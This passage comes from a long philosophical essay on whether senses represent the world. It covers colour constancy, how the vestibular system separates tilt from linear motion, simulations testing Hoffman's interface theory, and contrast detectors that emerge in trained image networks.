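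Davies (2018), in *Colour vision and seeing colours*, holds that an animal has colour vision if and only if it can achieve colour constancy, which depends on its ability to discriminate differences in surface reflectance and differences in the light. The animal needn't see surfaces as belonging to categories such as red or blue. Like Akins, Davies thinks that ordinary experience is a poor guide to what colour vision is. But Akins treats constancy as largely a by-product of detecting contrast rather than as essential to colour vision.

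Davies's two papers together have an odd consequence. If M.S. has a kind of colour constancy, and colour constancy is sufficient for colour vision, then a man who sorts coloured chips at random has colour vision. Davies could reply that the constancy of edges is only one component of the constancy that colour vision requires. That seems the better answer, since M.S. can use a difference in reflectance to see a boundary between two surfaces, but he can't say which of them is red.

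## How the balance system recovers tilt and motion from ambiguous signals

The sense of balance, like M.S.'s tracing of shapes, starts from signals that leave out a lot. One of its organs responds only while the head's rotation is changing, and the other responds the same way to a tilt as to a push. But in this case neuroscientists have good evidence that the brain works out what is missing, so it directly tests Akins's doubt that senses can decode their own responses.

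### Two organs in the inner ear

The semicircular canals, three in each ear, are fluid-filled tubes. When the head starts to turn, the fluid lags behind, like tea in a rotated cup, and bends a flexible partition called the cupula. Nerve fibres signal how far it bends. If the head keeps turning at the same speed, friction drags the fluid along until it moves with the canal, and the cupula straightens. *The functional significance of velocity storage and its dependence on gravity* (Laurens and Angelaki, 2011) puts the time constant of this decline at about 4 seconds, so only 5% of the signal remains after 12 seconds.

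The semicircular canals respond to angular acceleration. During a quick turn of the head, their signal follows the speed of the turn quite well, but during steady rotation their activity returns to its resting level. When the rotation stops, the fluid in the canals keeps moving for a while, and they signal a turn in the opposite direction.

The otolith organs respond to gravity and linear acceleration together. They work like a pendulum hanging from the ceiling of a car, which hangs towards the back both when the car speeds up and when it is parked facing uphill.

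Suppose someone sits upright in a chair that accelerates forward at 0.2 g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity. The otoliths receive a backward pull of 0.2 g and the usual downward pull of 1 g, which combine into a force about 11° away from straight down. If the chair instead stays in place and tips back by 11.5°, gravity alone pulls towards the back of the head with 0.2 g. The total force is 2% greater in the accelerating chair, but as *When gravity is not where it should be* explains, both cases displace the organ's hairs in the same way.

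### Recovering the speed of a turn

The canal signal declines because the fluid catches up with the head, and the fluid's speed depends on what the canals have signalled so far. A brain that kept a running total of the canal signal could therefore restore the part that is missing. If $c$ is the canal signal and the time constant is 4 seconds, the speed of the head is

$$\Omega(t) = c(t) + \frac{1}{4}\int_0^t c\,dt$$

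For example, if a chair suddenly starts turning at a steady 60° per second, the canals signal only 22° per second after 4 seconds. The running total is then 38° per second, which is the speed the fluid has reached, and adding the two gives the chair's actual speed of 60° per second.

Physiologists call the brain's version of this running total *velocity storage*. It can't be perfect, because nerve signals are noisy and the noise adds up too. A constant error of 1° per second in the canal signal would add 15° per second to the estimate within a minute. Laurens and Angelaki think the brain limits such errors by letting the total slowly leak away, which also makes the estimate of a real turn fade. Laurens (2022) reports in *The otolith vermis* that the canal signal vanishes within 15 to 20 seconds of steady rotation in the dark, whereas the sense of turning fades with a time constant of 10 to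 30 seconds. So people spun in a chair in the dark keep feeling the turn after their canals stop signalling it. Eventually they feel still, and when the chair stops, they feel they are turning the other way.

### Separating tilt from motion

The brain can distinguish a tilt from a push because a tilt is a rotation, which the canals respond to. *Multisensory Integration and Internal Models for Sensing Gravity Effects in Primates* points out that man-made navigation systems combine gyroscopes with accelerometers for the same reason.

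Let $G$ be the brain's estimate of gravity, as an arrow pointing in some direction relative to the head. $\Omega$ is the estimated rotation, $F$ is the combined pull on the otoliths and $A$ is the linear acceleration. Then

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = G \times \Omega \qquad\qquad A = G - F$$

The first equation uses the rotation to update the direction of gravity. The cross product is zero when the head turns about a vertical axis, as it should be, because looking left or right doesn't change which way is down. The second equation subtracts the otolith signal from the gravity estimate to get linear acceleration.

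In the chair that tips back, the canals signal a total rotation of 11.5°. The gravity estimate tilts towards the back of the head by that angle, giving it a backward component of 0.2 g. The otolith signal has the same backward component, so subtracting one from the other leaves no acceleration. In the chair that accelerates, the canals signal no rotation and the gravity estimate keeps pointing straight down. Gravity then doesn't account for the backward pull of 0.2 g in the otolith signal, and the subtraction yields a forward acceleration of 0.2 g.

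However, the canals can reveal that the head has tipped by 11.5° but not where it started. Errors also build up, since a false rotation of 1° per second amounts to a false tilt of 60° in a minute. Models of the system therefore add a term that slowly pulls the gravity estimate towards the otolith signal:

$$\frac{dG}{dt} = G \times \Omega + \frac{F - G}{\tau}$$

Here $\tau$ sets how slowly the correction acts. The correction works because linear accelerations seldom last long in everyday life, so the average force on the otoliths over a longer period is gravity. The brain can therefore use the otoliths to estimate absolute tilt and the canals to track changes in it.

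The otoliths also help to correct the sense of turning. Someone who sits up in bed in one second turns at about 90° per second, and the fluid in the canals is then moving at about 20° per second. When the movement stops, the canals signal that the person is falling backwards. Laurens and Angelaki argue that the brain cuts this false signal short because the otoliths detect no such fall. The otoliths can also prolong the sense of turning. People turning about a horizontal axis in the dark can go on feeling the turn indefinitely, because the direction of gravity keeps changing relative to the head.

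### Illusions of tilt during take-off

The correction towards the otolith signal causes an error when an acceleration lasts. In a chair that accelerates steadily at 0.2 g, the gravity estimate drifts towards the combined pull. After $2\tau$, the backward part of the estimate is about 0.17 g, which corresponds to a tilt of nearly 10°, and only 0.03 g is still interpreted as acceleration.

Pilots know this as the *somatogravic illusion*. Carriot, Mackrous and colleagues explain in *Toward a neuroergonomic understanding of spatial disorientation* (2026) that during take-off or a catapult launch, a pilot who can't see the horizon may feel that the nose has pitched up too far. The pilot may then push the nose down, which can increase the acceleration and strengthen the illusion. In simulator work they describe, pilots flew better after repeated exposure but still failed to recognise the illusion.

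The error depends on how long each movement lasts. *Learning capabilities to resolve tilt-translation ambiguity in goldfish* reports that people perceive side-to-side motion correctly if each cycle takes less than a quarter of a second, but mistake it for tilt if each cycle takes more than 20 seconds.

These illusions don't prove that the brain does the subtraction. A rival theory was that the brain only filters the otolith signal, treating fast changes as motion and slow ones as tilt, without using the canals. On that theory, a tilt and a push that affect the otoliths in the same way should produce the same responses in the brain.

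### Neurons that follow the motion

Angelaki and colleagues tested this in monkeys in 2004. They tilted the animals from side to side by up to 11.5°, once every two seconds, or moved them 20 cm to either side at the same rate. Each movement alone pulled on the otoliths with a peak of about 0.2 g. The researchers also combined the two so that the total pull either doubled or almost cancelled, while the monkey's sideways movement stayed the same. Some neurons in the brainstem and deep in the cerebellum responded to the sideways movement rather than to the total pull on the otoliths.

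Yakusheva, Shaikh and colleagues (2007), in *Purkinje Cells in Posterior Cerebellar Vermis Encode Motion*, found such responses in the nodulus and uvula, two neighbouring parts of the cerebellum. Purkinje cells carry the output of the cerebellum's cortex, and those here seemed to form a single population that encoded linear motion. Later recordings showed more variety. Laurens reports that of 229 Purkinje cells in this region, 81 responded selectively to linear motion, 71 to tilt, and the rest to neither.

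The motion cells pass the test of constancy because their response tracks the same movement even when the force at the sense organ doubles or nearly disappears. This is strong evidence against the filter theory. More surprisingly, the subtraction theory also predicts that a false signal from the canals should make the brain register a movement that isn't happening.

### A movement that never happened

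In 1999 Merfeld, Zupan and Peterka tested that prediction in people. They rotated each person at a constant speed about a vertical axis, stopped the rotation, and then tilted them. By then the canals were signalling a turn in the opposite direction. A real turn about the tilted axis would have kept changing the direction of gravity relative to the head. The otoliths registered no such change, so the subtraction should have left an acceleration, although there was none. The people's eye movements included a component that would have compensated for such an acceleration.

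In *Computation of linear acceleration through an internal model in the macaque cerebellum*, Laurens, Meng and Angelaki looked for the same error in single neurons. They rotated monkeys at 45° per second in darkness and, every 30 seconds, tilted them from 10° on one side of upright to 10° on the other. After 30 seconds of rotation, the canals had stopped responding to it. Each tilt then changed the canals' orientation relative to the axis of rotation, which made them respond again. If the tilt was forwards or backwards, they signalled a roll to one side that didn't occur.

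The researchers tested 58 neurons that responded to linear motion but not to tilt. After tilts that should have produced an illusory movement in their preferred direction, the neurons fired as if the monkey were accelerating at about 1.4 metres per second squared, compared with the model's prediction of about 1. The same tilts without the rotation produced no such response.

The first tilt in each run served as a control, because it came just as the rotation reached full speed, when the canals still signalled the rotation accurately. If the neurons followed only the roll signal, their response to this tilt should have been 62% as large as their later responses, but it was only 25% as large. The pull on the otoliths was the same throughout, so a theory based only on the otolith signal can't explain why the first response was smaller.

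### Real motion or unexpected motion?

Laurens proposes that these motion cells signal a *prediction error*, the difference between the force the brain expects at the otoliths and the force that arrives. *A unified internal model theory to resolve the paradox* had concluded that Purkinje cells here should respond less when an animal moves its own head, because the brain can use its motor commands to predict the result. *Cerebellar re-encoding of self-generated head movements* (Dugué, Tihy and colleagues, 2017) did find that most Purkinje cells in this region responded differently to active and passive movements in freely moving rats.

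In *Ground-truth encoding of self-motion in the primate cerebellar nodulus and uvula*, Mildren and Cullen (2026) found no such difference in monkeys. They trained two monkeys to move their heads forwards and backwards for a reward, then moved the monkeys' heads in the same way. Across 95 cells, the average sensitivity was the same in both conditions. When a monkey tried to move but a restraint prevented it, the 60 cells tested didn't change their firing, so motor commands apparently don't reach them. While the head was held up or down, another 38 cells fired at about the same rate whether the monkey or the experimenter had put it there. Mildren and Cullen suggest that the rats' active movements differed from the passive ones in speed and in the sensations they caused in the neck, and that the species may differ too.

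The dispute matters for what the cells' signals are about. If the cells respond only to surprises, the content of their signals might be "an unexpected push", which is partly about the brain's own predictions. The monkey results favour the simpler content "the head is accelerating this way". Mildren and Cullen call this "ground truth", but the signals can't always be accurate, because Laurens and colleagues made cells in the same region signal an acceleration that didn't exist.

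### Where the mistake comes in

In the rotating monkey, the canals signalled how their fluid was moving relative to the head, and the otoliths correctly registered the pull of gravity. If each signal is only about what is happening in its own organ, neither has to be false. The mistake comes later, in the neurons that combine the two signals and fire as if the monkey were accelerating.

The monkeys' eye movements give us a reason to think that these neurons represent motion, and not only a mismatch between the gravity estimate and the otolith signal. If the neurons only registered the mismatch, their signal in the rotating monkey would have been accurate, because the mismatch was real. But the monkeys' eyes also moved sideways after the tilts, which keeps the scene steady if the head is really moving sideways. The mismatch alone does not make that movement useful. As with the motor in *E.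 coli*, the response is useful only under a further condition, so we have a reason to call the signal false when the head is not moving sideways.

A receptor that signals only change can therefore contribute to a later state that tracks how things are and can be inaccurate. To produce that state, the brain has to add up the changes, take the level from another organ and rely on everyday accelerations being brief. Akins asked where the extra information for decoding would come from, and in this case physiologists can answer in detail.

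### A special case?

Akins could accept all of this, having claimed in 1996 only that not every sense can decode its signals. The balance system's success with tilt is no reason to assume that the skin can recover temperature, because the balance system has advantages that the skin lacks. Gravity has nearly the same strength everywhere on Earth, and every tilt is a rotation that a second organ can detect. When tepid water feels cool to a hand that was just in hot water, no second organ in the skin separates the water's temperature from the effect of the earlier heat.

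It does count against Akins's broader claim that systems for controlling movement seldom need an undistorted record of the world. Few senses are as closely tied to movement as the sense of balance. It steadies the eyes and keeps the body upright, and Mildren and Cullen note that people and monkeys with damage to the nodulus and uvula sway and fall in all directions. The brain has to tell tilt from motion to do these tasks, though it doesn't need a complete picture of the world.

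The brain's estimate is also narcissistic in Akins's sense, because it suits the movements that an animal on the ground usually makes. Laurens and Angelaki argue that it works best for movements lasting up to about three seconds, a trade-off that produces errors in longer ones. It is still an estimate of an acceleration that an engineer could measure, so it can be accurate or inaccurate.

### Is it only about the animal's own head?

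A head's tilt is its angle to the pull of the Earth, so sensing tilt tells the animal about more than its own head. This answers another possible objection, that tilt and motion are only states of the animal's head and so the sense isn't about the world outside. A spirit level strapped to the head would measure the same tilt whatever the animal needed, which makes tilt more objective than whether a box is too heavy for whoever is lifting it.

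Akins would still be right that the state always concerns the same single object. An animal can keep track of its tilt without any idea of other things that last through time and belong to kinds.

The cells in the nodulus and uvula may not determine what a monkey perceives. Gómez, Mildren and colleagues (2026), in *Visual motion does not bias gravity-referenced vestibular coding*, showed monkeys a rotating pattern of dots for at least 50 seconds, which can make people feel tilted. They then moved the monkeys sideways during brief periods of darkness. The dots did not change how the cells responded to the movement. Gómez and colleagues suggest that this region keeps a body-centred estimate of gravity for posture and reflexes, and that other areas combine it with vision.

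Some of those other areas do use gravity to deal with things outside the body. In *Gravity orientation tuning in macaque anterior thalamus*, Laurens, Kim and colleagues found cells tuned to the head's orientation relative to gravity, whatever landmarks were in view, and suggest that this pathway could influence perception and spatial thought. In a part of the monkey's visual cortex that helps it recognise objects, 63% of the cells with a consistent preference for an object's orientation kept that preference relative to gravity when the monkey tilted 25° to either side, even though the image on the retina had turned by about 40°. These cells relied on visual cues as well as signals from the body and the balance organs, so an estimate of the head's tilt may help a monkey see whether an object is upright.

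## Simulated organisms whose senses evolve for survival

The brain's estimate of tilt helps a monkey stay upright because it is usually about right. But an animal might do as well or better with signals that only sort things into good and bad for it. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection generally favours signals of this kind. If he is right, senses are generally narcissistic in the way Akins describes, and the evolution of our senses gives us reason to doubt that they show us how the world is.

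### Perception as a computer desktop

Hoffman's *interface theory* compares perception to a computer's desktop. Someone can delete a file by dragging a blue icon to a picture of a bin, although nothing inside the computer is blue or looks like a bin. The desktop is useful because it hides the circuits. According to Hoffman, the colours and shapes we perceive, and even space, are like the icons in that they guide our actions without resembling anything in the world.

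In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) gave the theory a form that simulations could test. They treat a perceptual strategy as a rule that assigns a perception to each state of the world. A naive realist strategy reproduces everything. A critical realist strategy preserves some relations among states, such as the order of amounts from small to large, while an interface strategy need not preserve any. In this debate, "true" or "veridical" perception therefore means roughly perception that preserves structure, as the traditional view requires.

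### Two codes for one resource

Suppose an organism needs a resource, such as salt, whose amount ranges from 1 to 100. The payoff is highest, at 50, when the amount is 50, and it falls by one for every unit above or below that, so amounts of 5 and 95 each have a payoff of 5.

The organism has only two signals. One possible code sorts amounts into little (1 to 49) and much (50 to 100). Another sorts them into good (25 to 75) and bad (everything else).

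An organism with the little-much code gets the same signal for 50 and 95, so when offered both it has to guess, and its average payoff is 27.5. An organism with the good-bad code takes the 50 every time. The little-much code is no help with this need because little and much are both worth 25 on average. Moving the boundary down would help a bit, but 50 and 95 would still produce the same signal.

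The good-bad code does better because it ignores the order of amounts. It gives 30 and 70 the same signal, which doesn't hurt the organism because both amounts have the same payoff.

### How "truth" died out

In the first games that Mark and colleagues ran, pairs of simulated organisms competed for three territories, each with some amount of food from 1 to 100. "Truth" organisms perceived the exact amounts and took the best territory available. "Simple" organisms perceived only green for amounts above some boundary and red for the rest. Perceiving exact amounts takes more time and energy, so the simple organism chose first, and the truth organism spent energy on about 20 bits of information while the simple one spent it on 3. An organism's payoff determined how well it reproduced. For most boundaries, simple organisms drove truth organisms to extinction.

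Simple still preserves order, since every green amount is larger than every red one. To test a strategy that doesn't, the researchers gave the resource a payoff that followed a bell curve peaking at 50, then entered three strategies. Under Truth, an organism perceived all 100 levels and knew the payoff of each. The other two strategies had only three signals each. The critical realist's signals covered three successive ranges of amounts, while the interface strategy grouped amounts by payoff, so its signal for the worst amounts covered both extremes.

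The truth strategy won when gathering information didn't reduce an organism's payoff. Against an interface opponent, truth organisms had an average payoff of 64.5, compared with 61.8 for interface organisms and 59.1 for critical realists. The interface strategy took over only once the deduction for truth's information exceeded about 4.3% of truth's payoff. That threshold fell to 2.8% with 30 territories and to 0.5% with 30 resources in each territory. Critical realists died out whenever the starting population included interface organisms.

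Truth therefore lost because perceiving 100 levels took more energy than perceiving three, which favors simpler senses but not distorted ones. The contest between the interface strategy and the critical realist is a better test of Hoffman's idea, because both had three signals. It supports the same conclusion as the good-bad code, that an organism with few signals and a single need, best met by an intermediate amount, does best to sort amounts by payoff.

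Mark and colleagues say they have shown only that selection *can* drive true perception to extinction, not that it always does. They modeled infinite, fully mixed populations of organisms that never learned, in an environment that never changed.

### The Fitness Beats Truth theorem

A later theorem is meant to show that the result is general, and it doesn't depend on the resources an organism uses to get information. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2017) compares two organisms with the same senses, needs and background knowledge of how common each state of the world is. When a signal arrives, the "truth" organism works out which state of the world is most probable and acts as if that state were certain. The "fitness-only" organism averages the payoff over all the states that could have produced the signal.

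If there are $n$ possible signals, the theorem puts the probability that fitness-only drives truth to extinction, across all possible payoffs and background probabilities, at no less than

$$\frac{n-3}{n-1}$$

This is one half for five signals and 98% for 101, but it guarantees nothing for two or three.

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods. One is rare and worth 20, and the other two are common and worth 4 and 3. The most probable food is the one worth 4 after the first of two signals and the one worth 3 after the second, so the truth organism follows the first signal. But the chance of getting the rare food is 1 in 5 after the second signal and only 1 in 13 after the first, so the average payoff is 6.6 after the second and 5 after the first.

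The truth organism in the example goes wrong because it considers only the most likely state of the world, not because it seeks the truth. It is like someone who leaves their umbrella at home because there is a 60% chance that it will stay dry. The fitness-only organism needs to know more about the world, since it has to take into account the probability of every state. Both organisms receive the same signals, so the theorem compares two ways of using a sense and doesn't show which senses will evolve.

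Prakash and colleagues explain that they gave the two strategies a common framework so that the strategies could compete. The abstract of the published version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020), makes the argument conditional on the assumption that perception involves inferring states of the objective world. The theorem is supposed to count against that assumption. But the winning strategy also infers how probable those states are, so its victory can't show that such inference is a mistake.

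With the good-bad code, the two organisms' strategies would always lead to the same choice, because every good amount is worth at least 25 and every bad amount is worth less than 25.

### One sense, several needs

Suppose the organism's need changes so that more of the resource is always better, and the payoff is half the amount, with a maximum that is still 50. The little-much code distinguishes amounts of 5 and 95, which are now worth 2.5 and 47.5, but the good-bad code gives them the same signal.

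The table gives the average payoff for an organism that chooses between two random amounts and knows which need it currently has. Choosing blindly would earn about 25.

| Code | Best at 50 | More is better |
|---|---|---|
| Good from 25 to 75, otherwise bad | 31 | 25 |
| Much from 50 up, otherwise little | 25 | 31 |
| Much from 35 up, otherwise little | 28 | 31 |

The first two codes each suit one need and are nearly useless for the other. If the organism has both needs equally often, the third code is the best of these, and it preserves order.

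In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues tested this idea by simulating evolution. They illustrate it with an imaginary frog that must lay its eggs in moderately salty water but finds the most nutritious fly larvae in fresh water. A sense that sorted pools only by how good they are for eggs wouldn't show the frog which pools have the best food.

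The simulated organisms lived among 11 levels of a resource and had two signals, red and green. Each population began with 1,000 organisms whose codes assigned red or green to each level at random. An organism made 100 choices in its lifetime, each among 2 to 11 levels. It always knew which payoffs applied and worked out whether red or green was worth more on average. Its code stayed the same whichever payoffs applied. Organisms with higher total payoffs left more offspring, which inherited the parent's code with occasional mutations. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of tasks, where a task was a set of payoffs for the 11 levels. They left out tasks in which more was always better or always worse, because those trivially favour order-preserving codes.

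With one task, an order-preserving code became the most common one in 8% of simulations. This rose to 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. These codes began at a disadvantage because only about 1% of all possible codes preserve order.

Even two tasks, rather than thousands, can favor order-preserving codes if the tasks are different enough. In another set of simulations with just two tasks per population, these codes won 10% of the time when the tasks' payoffs were almost identical, 91% of the time when the payoffs overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by about a tenth.

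Berke and colleagues conclude that people, who have countless goals, "perceive the world as it is". That conclusion goes well beyond the simulations, in which the typical winner with 2,000 tasks only split the 11 levels into a lower and an upper half. This split gives an organism a rough but usable measure of how much there is.

The argument also requires that the code can't change with the organism's needs. Berke and colleagues point out that a visual illusion persists even when people know it is one, but they acknowledge that psychologists disagree about how far goals affect perception. Toads seem to be a partial exception, since what they treat as prey changes with the season and motivation. Berke and colleagues also allow that if a sense has more dimensions than the animal has tasks, it could devote one dimension to each task, and that interface theory may be right about animals with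 few goals, perhaps including dung beetles.

Prakash and colleagues argued that changing needs make no difference to their theorem, because at any moment both organisms face the same payoffs. That is true of two organisms with the same senses. But an organism with the good-bad code can't tell 5 from 95, however often it recalculates its average payoffs.

### Cues that settle nothing alone

A single need can have the same effect if the payoff also depends on something that another sense detects. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez (2019) models a bark beetle that chooses a tree by its smell and bark colour. The strength of the smell ranges from 0 to 1, and the best strength is 0.2 on dark trees and 0.8 on light trees. The beetle's sense of smell has four signals, and the beetle can also see the bark.

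An order-preserving code for smell scored 0.66 on average. A code tuned only to light trees scored 0.39, and one tuned to the best smell strengths for both kinds of tree scored 0.44. The last code scored low because it gives the same signal to a smell that suits dark trees and one that suits light trees, so a beetle among light trees may choose a nearly worthless one. Part of the difference may come from how the beetle uses its signals, because with the order-preserving code it prefers the weakest smell on dark trees and the strongest on light ones. The order-preserving code scored highest once the best strengths for dark and light trees were more than about 0.15 apart.

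Martínez's explanation is that the sense of smell can't signal how good a tree is, because that depends on the bark. It does better to signal the strength of the smell, and a later stage can then work out how good the tree is. In the real balance system, the brain similarly combines signals from two organs, neither of which can distinguish tilt from motion by itself.

Angelucci and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for changing environments in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*. In their model, picking up apparently useless information raises an organism's fitness, up to a point, even compared with a rival that uses the same number of bits.

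In a recent preprint, Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, proves a general result that covers both sides of the debate. Let $f(w)$ be the payoff of a state of the world $w$ under one of the organism's tasks. For any two states, take the squared difference between their payoffs and average it over all the tasks, giving more weight to the more important ones:

$$\sigma^2(w_1, w_2) = \mathbb{E}\left[(f(w_1) - f(w_2))^2\right]$$

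Giving two states the same signal makes the organism worse at estimating payoffs if the average squared difference between their payoffs is more than zero, and does no harm if it is zero. For the amounts 5 and 95 in the example, the payoffs differ by 0 under one need and 45 under the other, so the average squared difference is about 1,000. With only the first need, it would be zero.

Given enough signals, the best fixed code therefore keeps every distinction that matters to at least one task and can drop the rest. Hoffman's result covers the case of a single task. Adding tasks can increase the number of distinctions an organism has to keep, but can't reduce it. Dalla Riva also proves that, under certain assumptions about mutation, evolution leads to such codes. Like Berke and colleagues, Dalla Riva assumes the code can't change from task to task.

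### Too much and too little

Even a single need can require more than a good-bad signal. Dalla Riva describes a 2015 argument by Anderson about how animals keep their internal conditions steady. An animal with too little salt and one with too much are both in a bad state, but they have to do opposite things. A code that sorts only by payoff gives them the same signal, so they know that something is wrong but not whether they need more salt or less.

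Hoffman's side has replied that megapode chicks look after themselves from the day they hatch, so they can keep their bodies in balance without first learning to perceive anything more accurately. This is a good answer to the idea that animals have to *learn* accurate perception, but it doesn't explain how a chick that is too hot could do the right thing if being too cold produced the same signal. The skin doesn't have this problem because being too hot and being too cold feel quite different, so its signals aren't a good-bad code, though they may still be narcissistic.

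### A signal of payoff is still about something

The good-bad code also carries a good deal of information about the resource. Its two signals cover 51 and 49 of the 100 possible amounts, as the little-much signals do. If all amounts are equally likely, each code carries almost one bit of information about the amount. The codes differ only in which amounts they group together.

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen has made a related objection. According to Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), which prints a response from Hoffman, Cohen charges that Hoffman and colleagues misunderstand representation, that their argument is really for accurate perception of payoffs, and that they can't call a perception false without first specifying its content. Hoffman's response refers to a 2015 reply to all three charges.

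One of Hoffman's favourite examples is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with brown beer bottles. He takes this as evidence that their perceptions are not accurate. Martínez reports Cohen's reply that the beetle may be correctly representing something shiny and brown. Whether the perception is accurate therefore depends on what its content is, as in the dispute about the toad and the pellet, and a theory that ties content to selected function could support either view.

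Prakash and colleagues stress that a payoff depends on the organism, its state and what it is doing, so the same thing can be worth a lot to a hungry lion and nothing to a rabbit. Hoffman can therefore say that payoffs are not part of the objective world. But Prakash and colleagues also say that once those three things are fixed, the payoff depends only on the state of the world. For a particular organism with a particular need, "good" means that the amount of the resource is between 25 and 75. If the signal for good occurs when the amount is 90, it is wrong about the resource, just as "too heavy for me" can be wrong about a box.

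The signals don't resemble amounts of salt, and Dalla Riva's result would hold if we swapped their labels. But a signal needn't resemble what it is about, any more than the word "coffee" resembles coffee. Edelman accepts that perceptions may not resemble their objects but argues that they can still be truthful about relations, and expects evolution to favour such truthfulness.

### Does the argument undermine itself?

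Hoffman's argument relies on evolutionary theory, which biologists based on observations of fossils and living animals. If perception doesn't show us the world, it is unclear why anyone should trust those observations or the theory they support. *Debunking interface theory* (Bagwell, 2023) argues that this makes Hoffman's argument self-defeating.

In *There will never be a theory of everything*, Hoffman replies that scientific theories are provisional models and that a good one can lead to its own replacement. This is a fair reply, because we can legitimately use a theory to show where it breaks down. But then the argument, if it worked, would only give us a reason to revise either evolutionary theory or our trust in perception, without settling which.

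Another possible defence appeals to *Universal Darwinism*, the idea that selection operates on anything that copies itself with variation, whether or not animals and genes really exist. Bagwell argues that this defence leads to a fatal dilemma. It also seems to leave out the facts the argument most needs, which are how many tasks an organism has, how different they are and how many resources it takes to get information. The outcome of the simulations depends on these facts, and we know them only by observing organisms.

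### From simulated codes to real senses

Much also depends on which payoffs count as typical. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) prove, as Dalla Riva summarises it, that the payoffs of a single task almost never preserve the order of the world's states if there are many states. For example, there are about 40 million ways to rank 11 amounts from worst to best, and only one matches their order from smallest to largest. But most of these rankings jump about, so that 6 might be excellent, 7 deadly and 8 excellent again. Berke and colleagues assume that similar amounts usually have similar payoffs, and they argue that perceiving amounts would otherwise be pointless. The theorem about fitness and truth faces the same objection, because it also covers payoffs that jump about.

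All the models assume that a resource really exists in some amount and that the payoff depends on that amount. They can show which differences in amount a sense is likely to keep, but not that space or physical objects are unreal.

The simulations also don't measure accuracy in the sense that matters for aboutness. A comment on Leiter Reports (2019) describes an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, in which a prey animal's visual system registers a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away, which makes the animal more likely to survive. If the visual system shortens every distance by a third, it preserves their order, so it would count as veridical in the simulations. But if it represents the distance itself, it is wrong every time. Conversely, an organism with the good-bad code can be right about whether an amount is between 25 and 75 without preserving order at all.

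Real senses sometimes give the same response to very different amounts of a stimulus. A cold receptor, for example, can fire steadily at the same rate at very different temperatures, which looks like part of an interface code. But the simulations treat a sense as a single signal, whereas the skin has several kinds of receptor and the brain can compare them. Whether a sense preserves the order of amounts therefore depends on all its signals together and on what the animal does with them.

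The models predict, and biologists could test, that a fixed sense used for several activities should distinguish amounts it would not need to distinguish for just one of them. The few cases above roughly fit. The signal that *E. coli* sends to its motors has one use and leaves out the concentration level. The sense of balance is used for both gaze and posture, and it recovers tilt as well as motion. Two cases are not much evidence, and a better test would compare closely related species that use the same sense for different numbers of activities.

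## Contrast detectors inside trained neural networks

Related species differ in so many ways that biologists can't easily isolate what makes one species' senses more selective than another's. Artificial neural networks make such comparisons much easier, because a researcher can take two networks that differ in one design feature, train them on the same pictures and record every signal in both. Networks trained to recognise objects in photographs develop contrast detectors without being designed to, so Akins's question applies to them too.

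A neural network consists of layers of *units*, or neurons. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing negative totals with zero, to produce its output, or *activation*. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The activations of a layer with 1,000 units form a list of 1,000 numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. Anthropic's work on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet uses *feature* to mean a meaningful concept that corresponds to a direction in that space. For example, moving in that direction might raise the first unit's activation by 3 for every 1 that it lowers the second's. If the direction involves only one unit, the feature is a single neuron.

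### Colour edges and texture edges

In the image networks that researchers have examined closely, most units in the first layer respond either to an edge between light and dark at a particular angle or to a contrast between colours, such as blue next to yellow.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less expected kind of contrast detector, found about a third of the way through an image network called InceptionV1. It identifies 15 units that respond when a small region has a fine pattern on one side and a coarse or smooth one on the other. The researchers checked this by adjusting random noise until it activated a unit strongly, looking at the photographs that activated the unit most, and measuring its response to artificial patterns. Each unit responded best to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered all 360 degrees.

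High-low units get their input from two groups of units in earlier layers, one for fine textures and one for coarse ones. Each high-low unit has positive weights for fine texture on one side and negative weights for it on the other, and the reverse for coarse texture. A uniform texture therefore has little effect on it, as uniform light does on a retinal cell with a centre and a surround.

In photographs, the units often respond where a sharply focused object meets a blurred background, for example at the edge of a hummingbird's head. But they also respond where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark.

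The high-low units mainly help to detect where objects end. Of the 20 units in the next layer most strongly connected to them, eight help to detect boundaries. One of these eight responds to vertical boundaries whichever side has the finer texture, and also to edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. The researchers found similar high-low units in three other networks, at nearly the same relative depth.

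Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) reports that early studies of InceptionV1 found almost no clearly interpretable units in its last layer. It also reports that after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret.

### A narrow optic nerve

In *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*, Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) asked why the retina and the visual cortex have such different cells. They trained networks to sort small greyscale pictures into ten categories. The first two layers stood for the retina and the rest for the visual areas of the brain.

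When the retina's output layer had 32 channels, each applying one pattern of weights across the whole picture, most of its units responded to edges at particular angles. When it had only four, two or one channels, centre-surround units appeared there instead, and the units for angled edges appeared one layer later. Mammals have these cells in roughly the same order, and their optic nerve also has a limited number of fibres.

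Reducing the number of channels reduces both the number of units and the number of types of unit, so the researchers also trained a version in which each unit could have its own weights. Centre-surround units still appeared, so the number of units mattered, rather than the number of types. Centre-surround units also appeared when the researchers added a step in every layer that scaled each response by the activity around it, as real visual systems do.

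Akins explains the peculiarities of a sense mainly by what matters to the animal. These networks had no needs and were not trained to detect contrast, but they developed contrast units because the signals had to pass through a narrow layer. A contrast signal may therefore sometimes be an efficient way to send a picture, with no particular relevance to the animal's survival.

The task influenced the retina's output more when the "brain" had fewer layers. The output then discarded more of the picture but separated the ten categories better. Lindsey and colleagues predict a similar difference between small vertebrates such as frogs and large ones such as primates.

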